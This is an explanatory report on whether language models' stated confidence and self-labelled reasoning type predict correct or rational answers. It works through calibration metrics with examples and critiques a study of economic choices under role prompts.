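# Do a language model's stated confidence and stated reasoning type predict whether its answer is correct or rational?

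## The two signals and how their usefulness is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. When a user asks the model how sure it is of an answer, it replies with a number such as 95% or a phrase such as "almost certain". This reply is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized or verbal confidence. Developers use it to decide which answers to show, pass to a human expert or discard. Users less often ask the model to label its own reasoning, usually as intuitive or analytical. This label is its stated reasoning type.

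A model generates its stated confidence and stated reasoning type as text, the same way it generates the answer. Nothing in that process forces the confidence number to match how often the model is right, or the reasoning label to match the computation behind the answer, so experiments are needed to check whether they do. Researchers have run a great many such experiments on stated confidence but very few on stated reasoning type.

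### Asking for confidence and for a reasoning type

The request usually takes a line or two in the prompt, the text that a user or developer sends to the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a typical request, which asks the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Other prompts ask for a number from 0 to 100, or offer a short list of phrases that the researcher later converts into numbers. Asking for the reasoning type has much less precedent. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a study of economic choices, asks for both signals in one prompt. For each question the model returns a choice, a confidence between 0 and 1, a brief explanation and a letter, either A for reasoning based more on intuition or B for reasoning based more on analysis and calculation.

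Both requests are appealing largely because they don't require access to a model's internals. Someone with full access can compute token confidence, a score built from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, but many commercial models return only text. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, notes that stated confidence is the only confidence measure available for many widely deployed models. Stated confidence also requires only one reply, whereas another outside method involves asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

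Even when researchers can read token probabilities, these measure how likely a particular wording is, whereas a stated confidence number at least refers to the claim itself. A true claim that could be phrased in twenty ways may have a low probability in each phrasing. A false sentence can also have a high probability because each word follows naturally from the last, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

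The intuitive and analytical labels come from psychology. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes a System 1 that is fast, automatic and intuitive, and a System 2 that is slow, deliberate and effortful. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives recognising a face as an example of System 1 and planning as an example of System 2. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) associates System 2 with more accurate and more rational decisions, which is the basis for hoping that an "analytical" label marks a better answer.

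Intuitive reasoning can still be correct. *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) treats System 1 as a set of heuristics with its own properties, without which people could hardly walk or drive. Specialists also disagree about which label fits a language model. Roitman calls ordinary models System 2 machines because they write token by token and can spell out intermediate steps. The *From System 1 to System 2* survey likens ordinary models to System 1 and only reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, to System 2. Since experts give the same kind of model opposite labels, it is hard to say what would make a model's own choice of label accurate.

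High stated confidence and the analytical label may also pick out different answers, which matters to a developer who trusts both. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025), models aligned to System 1 answers committed to them more definitively, while models aligned to System 2 showed more uncertainty, both in their token probabilities and in words like "might". This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment did not ask models to label their own reasoning.

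### Correct answers and rational answers

An answer is correct if it matches a known right answer. For example, a model that gives 3 as the remainder when 23 is divided by 4 is correct, however it got there. An answer is rational if it fits a chosen standard of choice or belief. Bini and colleagues use the usual standard from economics. Preferences should follow expected utility, the rule that a gamble is worth the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Beliefs should follow Bayes' law, the probability rule for updating on new evidence.

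One of their questions, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky first asked in 1979, shows the difference. In the first case, you receive $1,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure $500. In the second, you receive $2,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. In both cases, the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000 at even odds, and the sure option leaves you with $1,500. Most people choose the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues score that pattern as human-like, meaning irrational in the way most human participants were. They score choosing the sure option both times as rational, and the remaining patterns as "other".

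Replies here are scored by whether they agree with a standard rather than whether they are true, and the standard involves a judgement. Expected utility alone would also permit someone who likes risk to gamble both times, so counting that pattern as "other" adds an assumption that a rational agent is risk-averse. A different researcher could choose another standard and get different rates of rationality from the same replies.

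On questions about beliefs, the correct answer is usually also the rational one, because Bayes' law often yields a single right number. But a forecaster with good evidence for a 70% chance of rain holds a rational belief even if the day stays dry, and a lucky guess can be correct without being rational.

If a model states a confidence of 0.9 on arithmetic questions, nine in ten of those answers should be right, which a researcher can check. For the choice between a gamble and a sure $500, it is unclear what 0.9 is the probability of. A researcher can still test whether the more confident choices are more often rational by replacing "right" with "rational" in the formulas below. But a poor result would be ambiguous, because the model may have been rating something else, such as how strong its preference is.

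### Early history, 2022 to 2023

The first studies of stated confidence used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are not a guide to current systems. None of the four studies described here asked a model to state its reasoning type.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state a confidence along with its answer. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, each pairing one of GPT-3's own answers with a confidence equal to its measured accuracy on that type of problem. The skill transferred unevenly to unfamiliar problems. On questions with several acceptable answers, the stated confidences had a mean squared error of 0.220, against 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.341 for a fixed guess. On multiplication and division, the stated confidences (0.155) did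 no better than the fixed guess (0.153), and token probabilities (0.104) did better than both.

Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability the model gave to the word "True". They also trained a model to predict, before it proposed any answer, whether it would get the question right. Larger models were better at judging their own answers. Neither measure is stated confidence as this report uses the term, because researchers read it from the model's internal probabilities, not from a number the model writes.

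By 2023, widely used models had been further trained on human ratings of their replies, and there was evidence that this damaged the calibration of their internal probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that asking a model to state its confidence could avoid this problem. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers. Asking for two guesses instead of one reduced the error to 0.050. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the error for a single guess was still 0.389.

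Xiong and colleagues found less encouraging results. Across five models and eight datasets, the stated confidence values mostly fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, much as people express confidence. GPT-4 did best, with an average calibration error of 0.18, but its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Calibration and the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones therefore need separate measures.

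### The measures, with one example

Suppose a model gives *n* answers. Answer *i* has stated confidence $c_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between the level of confidence and the share of answers that are right at that level: of the answers given with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. For calibration the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size:

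$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_g-\text{confidence}_g\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve itself can be ignored here. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

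$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}+\tfrac12\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{right answers}\times\text{wrong answers}}$$

Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

Now take a model that gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and uses only two confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

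The model is overconfident by 0.20 at both levels, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20.

AUROC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 60 × 10 = 600 pairs, the two are tied in 60 × 20 + 10 × 10 = 1,300, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the other 200. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (600 + 650) / 2,100, or about 0.595, which is slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

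Each right answer adds a squared error of 0.0025 if the stated confidence was 0.95, or 0.09 if it was 0.70. Each wrong answer adds 0.9025 at 0.95, or 0.49 at 0.70. The errors for the 100 answers add up to 24, so the Brier score is 0.24. A model that always gave 0.70 would score 0.21, which is better. By this measure, the stated confidences are less useful than the overall accuracy alone.

The stated confidences are still somewhat useful as a filter. A developer who keeps only answers above 0.9 keeps 80 of them, and accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. This filter discards 10 right answers along with 10 wrong ones, and it keeps 20 of the 30 errors, each with a stated confidence of 0.95. Only one cut-off is worth trying here because there are only two confidence values. If there were more, the developer would also have to work out which cut-off to use.

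Details of the formulas can change the results a good deal. The AUROC formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins, whereas *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives ties half credit. With strict wins only, the example would score 600 / 2,100, or 0.286, and look far worse than guessing. Ties are very common in stated confidence, because models reuse a handful of round numbers, but rare in most statistical scores. The formula for ECE varies too. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each group, Kim and Kang use ten groups of equal width, and Tian and colleagues describe a version that squares the gaps, which would turn the example's 0.20 into 0.04.

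### Why calibration and ranking come apart

A model that always gives 0.70 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant of this kind to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Real models come close to this behavior. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, even though its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

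Two signals can be similarly well calibrated but differ greatly in how well they detect errors. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the stated confidence of a model that answers questions about images with a signal read from inside the model. On clean images, the model was right 99% of the time and both signals were almost perfectly calibrated. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 for detecting errors, while the internal signal had an AUROC of 0.92.

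Training can produce the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with a reward equal to correctness minus the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model at first used almost only a few high confidence values, and it learned to shift between them until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. A falling ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model has got better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

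The Brier score is harder to fool. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probability. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, point out that ECE is not, because trivial forecasts can also bring it to zero. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows what the Brier score adds:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

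Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over groups. Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy *a*. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*). In the example, the three are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.21, so the score is again 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.24. Overconfidence worsens the score more than separating the answers improves it.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied this decomposition to 842 questions. They compared recalibrated stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had a better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%, which also limited its resolution.

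The opposite failure, in which confidence is poorly calibrated but still separates right answers from wrong ones, is less of a problem. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. The 0.95 is far too high as a probability, but a cut-off at 0.97 would remove every error. The table compares this case with the others.

| Signal (70 of 100 answers right) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
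|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| The example: 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.595 |
| The example, relabelled 0.75 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.595 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The third row shows why poor calibration is often repairable. With enough past answers whose outcomes are known, a developer can replace each stated confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value. This removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged because, as *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes, a strictly monotone rescaling does not change the ranking. Relabelling cannot make a constant confidence value informative. Kim and Kang provide a milder real case. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433 and an average AUROC of 0.702, which makes it a poor estimate of probability but still useful for deciding which answers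 to check first. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. Kim and Kang recommend reporting both kinds of measure, which seems right because a user who reads "95%" on a screen will take it as a probability.

A high AUROC can also be misleading. When questions vary in difficulty, it may reflect only the model's ability to spot hard questions, not its ability to judge a particular answer. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 such questions, with ten answers to each and a confidence score that depended only on the question's difficulty. Right and wrong answers to the same question got the same score, yet the AUROC was 0.83.

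These measures carry over only in part to the stated reasoning type. "Analytical" is not a probability, so neither ECE nor the Brier score applies until somebody converts the labels into numbers. Discrimination does apply. Suppose the 80 answers at 0.95 had instead been labelled analytical and the other 20 intuitive. For a signal with two values,

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_{\text{right}}-p_{\text{wrong}})$$

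where $p_{\text{right}}$ is the share of right answers labelled analytical and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ the share of wrong ones. Here these are 60/70 and 20/30, and the result is 0.595 as before. The blind spot carries over as well. A model that labels every calculation analytical and every question of taste intuitive may only be describing the question, and its label would then predict good answers wherever the calculations happened to be the easier part of the test.

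## A study of both signals in economic choices

Bini and colleagues' study of economic choices appears to be the only published one that tests both signals together against a standard of rationality. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, issued it as a working paper in January 2026. Bini and colleagues mainly studied whether language models share the biases of human decision-makers. Near the end of the paper, they use the two signals as a possible explanation of why changing the prompt changes the answers. They seem to have added this analysis late, since their April 2025 draft includes prompts asking for confidence and reasoning type but does not use the replies to explain anything.

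### The models, the questions and the template

The study covers twelve models from 2022 to 2024, three each from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families. In each family, the three are a large benchmark model (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 70B), a smaller model of the same generation and an older one. None of the twelve is a reasoning model, and all are now several generations behind current models.

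The sixteen questions come from classic experiments on human bias. Six concern preferences, such as choices between gambles, and ten concern beliefs. One belief question asks whether a large or a small hospital records more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. The correct answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5 (temperature controls how random the output is). Bini and colleagues treat every call to a model as a separate participant, but 100 calls to GPT-4 are more like one person answering the same question 100 times than like 100 people.

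The template fixes the order of the four fields: choice, confidence, explanation, reasoning type. A model that writes from left to right therefore writes its choice before either signal. Five of the six preference questions put two scenarios into one call, and the model fills in all four fields for the first scenario before the second. The researchers then classify the pair of choices as a single response. Their regressions have one row per pair, so they must have merged the two confidence numbers into one and the two reasoning labels into one, but they do not explain how.

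Two of the belief questions don't follow the template and have no separate confidence field. Bini and colleagues test overprecision by asking the model for 90% confidence intervals on twenty facts, and overestimation by asking it how many of ten investment questions it got right.

### The lottery pair and the other preference questions

The choice between a gamble and a sure amount, first with $1,000 in hand and then with $2,000, offers the same final amounts both times. If *W* is the wealth the decision-maker had beforehand and *u* the utility of total wealth, both scenarios come down to one comparison:

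$$\tfrac12u(W+1000)+\tfrac12u(W+2000)\quad\text{against}\quad u(W+1500)$$

An expected-utility maximiser with a strict preference must therefore choose the same way twice. It chooses the sure option if *u* is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, and the gamble if *u* is convex. If *u* is a straight line, both options have the same expected utility and any pattern of choices is allowed, including the one most people show. Bini and colleagues build risk aversion into their scoring, which amounts to assuming that *u* is concave.

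The obvious calculation, comparing expected amounts of money, gives a tie here. A model could do it correctly, label its reasoning analytical, and still land in any of the three scoring categories, depending on how it broke the tie.

The table lists all six preference questions, with the share of rational responses from the four benchmark models under the ordinary prompt. Bini and colleagues explain their scoring only for the lottery pair. The "fits the standard" entries for the other five questions are inferences from the same standard and the prompts in their appendix.

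| Question | Options | Fits the standard | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery pair | A: gamble; B: sure amount | B twice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Long odds | A: 0.1% chance of winning, then of losing, $5,000; B: sure gain, then sure loss, of $5 | B twice | 92% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Waiting a day | A: $100; B: $110 a day later; first starting today, then in 30 days | Same letter twice, B if patient | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
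| Even bet | Accept or turn down a 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100 | Accept | 100% | 34% | 12% | 100% |
| Five-minute drive | Yes or no to a trip that saves $5, on a $15 item, then on a $125 item | Same answer twice | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two urns | Bet on an urn with a known or an unknown mix of colours, first on red, then on black | Not the known urn twice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Several of these rows also need extra assumptions. The long-odds pair has the same tie as the lottery pair, because 0.1% of $5,000 is $5. The even bet requires risk aversion to be mild. With logarithmic utility, accepting is better only if

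$$(W+110)(W-100)>W^2,$$

which holds when wealth is above $1,100. In the urn question, someone who thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown urn has no reason to prefer either urn, so choosing the known urn twice breaks no rule. All four benchmark models did so in every response, and the scoring counts this as human-like.

The researchers classed none of Claude 3 Opus's 100 responses to the five-minute drive problem as rational or human-like. If they counted both consistent patterns as rational (making the trip for both items or for neither), Claude must have refused the trip for the cheap item and made it for the expensive one every time, which is the reverse of the human pattern. More likely, they counted only one of the consistent patterns as rational. Expected utility theory doesn't justify that, because whether $5 is worth five minutes is a matter of taste.

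None of this makes the scoring unreasonable, but a signal that predicts agreement with this fairly particular decision-maker might not predict agreement with another.

### Results under the ordinary prompt

The larger and more advanced models were less rational on questions about preferences but more rational on questions about beliefs. After accounting for differences between model families, the large models were 33 percentage points less likely to give a rational response on preferences than smaller models of the same generation, and 23 points less likely than older models. On beliefs, they were 24 and 41 points more likely, respectively. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback pulls models towards human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find the statistically right answer on beliefs, but they did not test either idea.

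These results come from repeated answers to a small number of questions, and the analysis of the signals uses only the six preference questions.

### How role prompts moved the answers and both signals

Bini and colleagues then added one sentence to the start of the prompt, telling the model to think of itself either as a rational investor who decides by expected utility or as a real-world retail investor (an ordinary member of the public). The rational-investor sentence raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4.3 percentage points, and the retail-investor sentence lowered it by 3.9. On belief questions, the rational-investor effect was 3.3 points, significant only at the 10% level, and the retail-investor effect was close to zero. The researchers therefore left belief questions out of the rest of the study, so it has no result on whether either signal predicts a correct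 answer.

What followed was a mediation analysis, a method for asking whether a treatment works through some intermediate variable. Here the treatment is the role prompt, the outcome is a rational or human-like answer, and the proposed intermediates are the two signals. The researchers reduced confidence to a yes-or-no variable, "high confidence", which means a stated value above 0.9, the median in their sample. They estimated three things: how the prompt changes each signal, how the signals relate to the answers, and how much of the prompt's effect on the answers remains once the regression includes the signals. For rational answers, the last regression has the form

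$$\Pr(R=1)=\Phi(\alpha_i+\beta P+\gamma H+\delta S)$$

where *R* is 1 for a rational answer, *P* is 1 under the role prompt, *H* is 1 for high confidence and *S* is 1 for the analytical label. Each model *i* has its own intercept $\alpha_i$, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the total into a probability. The table gives the results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

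| Estimate | Rational-investor sample | Retail-investor sample |
|---|---|---|
| Change in high confidence under the role prompt | +6.6 (2.0) | −6.0 (3.1) |
| Change in analytical label under the role prompt | +11.4 (4.1) | −8.0 (3.3) |
| Rational answers: difference with high confidence | +14.3 (14.2) | +32.2 (12.3) |
| Rational answers: difference with analytical label | +40.0 (12.4) | +37.7 (15.6) |
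| Human-like answers: difference with high confidence | −35.0 (18.7) | −58.1 (18.0) |
| Human-like answers: difference with analytical label | −20.1 (10.5) | −19.9 (12.9) |
| Role prompt's effect on rational answers, without the signals | +4.3 (1.7) | −3.9 (1.9) |
| Role prompt's effect on rational answers, with the signals | +0.1 (1.0) | −0.5 (2.5) |

Taken at face value, the analytical label is a strong sign of a rational answer, with a difference of about 40 points in both samples. High confidence is a less consistent sign, because its link with rational answers is not statistically significant in the first sample and is more than twice as large in the second.

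High confidence is linked more strongly to fewer human-like answers than to more rational ones. Every answer is classed as rational, human-like or "other", so a fall in one category must be matched by a rise in the others. In the first sample, high confidence goes with 35 points fewer human-like answers but only 14 points more rational ones, which implies about 21 points more "other" answers. In the second sample, the implied increase is about 26 points. These figures are approximate because the estimates come from separate regressions. A developer who kept only high-confidence answers would see a smaller share of human-like mistakes but a larger share of less familiar ones. The analytical label looks better in this respect because it goes with about 20 points fewer "other" answers.

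### Why the prompt's effect nearly vanishes

Once the regression includes both signals, the effect of the rational-investor prompt falls from 0.043 to 0.001. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear regression, where the total effect of the prompt splits exactly into a direct part and a part that runs through each signal:

$$\text{total}=\text{direct}+(\text{prompt}\to H)\,\gamma+(\text{prompt}\to S)\,\delta$$

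With the published figures, the confidence part is 0.066 × 0.143, or about 0.009. The label part is 0.114 × 0.400, or about 0.046, because the prompt produces 11 points more analytical labels and answers with that label are 40 points more likely to be rational. The two parts sum to 0.055, somewhat more than the 0.042 drop. The sum need not match the drop exactly, because the published regressions are not linear and do not all use the same sample, but the label clearly accounts for most of the drop.

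Bini and colleagues' regressions do not establish their conclusion that role prompts affect answers "through confidence and reasoning type". Suppose a model chooses first, then labels every rational choice "analytical" and every other choice "intuitive". If 25 of its 100 answers are rational under the ordinary prompt and 29 of 100 are under the role prompt, the role prompt raises the share of "analytical" labels by 4 percentage points. The label predicts rationality perfectly, and the prompt has no remaining effect once the label is controlled for. The mediation analysis would show that the label fully mediates the prompt's effect, even though the label did not influence any choice.

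This is more than a theoretical worry because the template has the model write its choice before either signal. The exception is the second choice in the paired questions. By then the model has already written its confidence and label for the first scenario, and these could affect the choice despite the instruction to treat the scenarios as separate. An internal state could also produce both the choice and the label, in which case the label would reflect the cause of the choice without being that cause.

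The wording of the role prompt is another problem, because a model told to be a rational investor who uses expected utility may call its reasoning analytical regardless of how it chooses. The researchers assigned only the prompts, not the signals. To show that a signal affects the choice, they would have to change it while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, for instance by writing the label into the reply before the model chooses.

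The near-zero remainder means that, among answers from the same model with the same two signals, knowing which prompt produced an answer added almost nothing on average to a forecast of whether it was rational. That is somewhat encouraging for someone who only wants to filter answers and doesn't care about causes.

### What the prediction rests on

How encouraging this result is depends on where the 40 points come from. The analysis below uses the published tables but is not Bini and colleagues' own.

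The regressions have about 14,300 rows but only six questions. The researchers rightly cluster their standard errors by question, because 100 answers to one question carry much less information than answers to 100 questions. But clustered errors are reliable only with many clusters, usually a few dozen. A common rough correction compares each estimate with a *t* distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. With six questions, an estimate must then be at least 2.57 times its standard error, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. For the analytical label, this ratio is 3.2 in the rational-investor sample, which is significant, and 2.4 in the retail-investor sample, which narrowly misses. For high confidence, the ratios are 1.0 and 2.6, so only the retail-investor estimate is significant, and only narrowly. Even for the estimate of 40 points, the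 corrected 95% interval runs from about 8 to 72.

The two samples also overlap. Each combines the answers to one role prompt with the same set of answers to the ordinary prompt, so half the data in the second sample repeats data from the first. Agreement between the two estimates for the label is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the samples were independent.

A larger problem is that the regressions have an intercept for each model but none for each question. Under the ordinary prompt, the four benchmark models and six preference questions make 24 combinations. In 18 of them, the model's 100 responses were either all rational or all irrational, so no signal can separate rational from irrational answers within any of those combinations. If the signals predict anything there, it must be because they differ between questions or between models.

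The shares in the table of questions give a rough measure of this. If each of the 2,400 responses is scored 1 if rational and 0 if not, about 82% of the variance lies between the 24 combinations of model and question, and 18% lies between repeated answers by one model to one question. The model intercepts roughly remove each model's average. Once that average is removed, about three quarters of the remaining variance is between questions. These proportions could differ in the full sample, which includes eight other models for which the researchers published bar charts instead of numbers, and role prompts that may have added some variation.

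The reasoning label could predict rationality just by tracking which question was asked. GPT-4 was always rational about waiting a day for an extra $10 and never rational about the two urns. If it tended to call its reasoning analytical on the first question and intuitive on the second, the label would predict rationality very well across the two questions but wouldn't help anyone choose among its 100 answers to either one. Confidence works the same way in the simulation by Xia and colleagues, where it depends only on a question's difficulty.

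Prediction between questions can still be useful, because a developer with a mixed stream of questions might want to know which ones a model handles badly. But this use depends on new questions resembling the old ones, and six questions are a very small sample of the economic choices that people might put to a model.

For some models a signal may not have varied at all, which an average over all twelve would hide. On the rational-investor prompt, the regression of high confidence has 11,911 rows, while the regression of rational answers has 14,308. The difference of 2,397 is almost exactly two models' worth of data, probably because a probit regression with an intercept for each model must drop any model whose outcome never changes. If so, two of the twelve models stayed on the same side of 0.9 in every answer. By the same reasoning, one model gave a single reasoning label throughout that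 sample, and three models stayed on one side of 0.9 throughout the retail-investor sample.

Bini and colleagues did not publish the counts needed to calculate AUROC for either signal, so their results cannot be put on the same scale as those from benchmark studies of correctness.

### Whether a signal means the same under every prompt

Each published regression pools answers from two prompts and estimates one slope for high confidence and one for the stated reasoning type. This assumes that each signal is equally informative on the probit scale under both prompts. That assumption is doubtful when a prompt encourages the signal.

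Suppose that under the ordinary prompt, half of a model's answers carry the analytical label, and 40% of those are rational, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall rate is then 25%. Under the role prompt, 80% carry the label, and 30% of those are rational, compared with 26% of the rest. The overall rate rises to about 29%, an increase close to the size of the real effect, but the label predicts rationality much less well. A pooled linear regression would estimate a gap of about 20 points between the two labels, although the true gap is 30 points under the ordinary prompt and 4 under the role prompt.

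To test for this, the three prompts could go into one regression of roughly 21,500 responses:

$$R_{iqk}=\alpha_{iq}+\gamma H_{iqk}+\delta S_{iqk}+\sum_{p}P_{p}\left(\beta_p+\theta_pH_{iqk}+\lambda_pS_{iqk}\right)+\varepsilon_{iqk}$$

The model is *i*, the question is *q* and the response is *k*. $P_p$ is 1 if the response came from role prompt *p*, either the rational or the retail investor, and the ordinary prompt is the baseline. The intercept $\alpha_{iq}$ absorbs each model's average rationality on each question, so the slopes reflect only differences among one model's answers to the same question. The slopes γ and δ measure how informative the signals are under the ordinary prompt, and $\theta_p$ and $\lambda_p$ measure how much this changes under each role. If all the θ and λ terms are zero, the signals are equally informative under all three prompts. A negative λ for the rational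 investor would mean that the prompt had inflated the label. A linear model is easier to interpret here than a probit, whose interaction coefficients do not translate directly into differences in probability.

This is an ordinary design. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) uses a regression of the same form to test whether a change of context alters how strongly models respond to price and quality. The regression multiplies an indicator for the context by the price or quality ratio and includes separate intercepts for each pair of products and type of cue. Bini and colleagues already have the data to run an equivalent regression, but with six questions the estimates of the interaction terms would be imprecise.

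The published results give a hint of the answer. The two samples share their ordinary-prompt half, so any difference between their slopes has to come from the role-prompt halves. The slope for the label is nearly the same in both samples (40 and 38 points), but the slope for high confidence is 14 points in the sample with the rational-investor prompt and 32 in the one with the retail-investor prompt. If each half counts equally, the slope for high confidence would be about 36 points higher under the retail-investor prompt than under the rational-investor prompt. Sampling error could easily explain a gap that large, so it is only a reason to run the test.

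Two other prompts in the study would test the two signals harder. One added a four-step procedure for computing expected utility to the rational-investor sentence and told models to write out the steps. The other added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human error and told models to avoid those errors. On the three questions about gambles, the procedure had no significant effect relative to the rational-investor sentence alone, and the summary lowered rational answers by 29 points. Models given a procedure would presumably call their reasoning analytical. If they did so without becoming more rational, the label would be unreliable in the situation where developers are most inclined to believe it. The researchers report neither signal for these prompts.

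### The letter B

In Bini and colleagues' example prompt, B is the rational choice in both scenarios and also the code for analytical reasoning. Language models can favour a letter regardless of its meaning, or repeat one they have just written. Either tendency would produce rational choices and analytical labels together without any reasoning.

The prompts in Bini and colleagues' appendix show that the overlap affects half of the preference questions. The lottery pair, the long-odds pair and the question about waiting a day all label their options A and B. In each, answering B twice best fits the standard, while the human-like pattern requires one A. The even bet uses "Accept" and "Turn down", the five-minute drive uses "Yes" and "No", and the urn question uses R1, R2, B1 and B2.

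Always preferring B cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer to the lottery pair every time, which required choosing A in the second scenario. A weaker preference for B could still inflate the link between the label and rational answers. A simple check would be to swap the option letters at random and ask for the words "intuitive" or "analytical" in place of A or B. With the existing data, the researchers could at least compare the label's slope on the three lettered questions with its slope on the others.

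### Other work on confidence and rational choice

No published study appears to have repeated these regressions on newer models or tested elsewhere whether a stated reasoning type predicts rational choice. Several studies address different but closely related questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is the closest study on confidence. It tested models up to GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts, each to write a piece of code, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that half were within the model's ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

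They then asked whether the decisions were rational given the stated chances. A rational agent should accept whenever its chance of success is above some threshold, which may depend on how much money it has. Barkan and colleagues found the threshold that best fitted each model's decisions at each level of wealth *w*, and a single threshold per level correctly classified nearly all of them. At the threshold $p_T$ the agent is indifferent, so

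$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

which makes it possible to work out the model's utility function one dollar at a time. For example, set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. A model that starts accepting at 70% must have 0.7 + 0.3*u*(−1) = 0, so losing a dollar costs it 2.33 times what winning one brings. The recovered utility functions all rose with wealth, as rationality requires, and every model was averse to risk.

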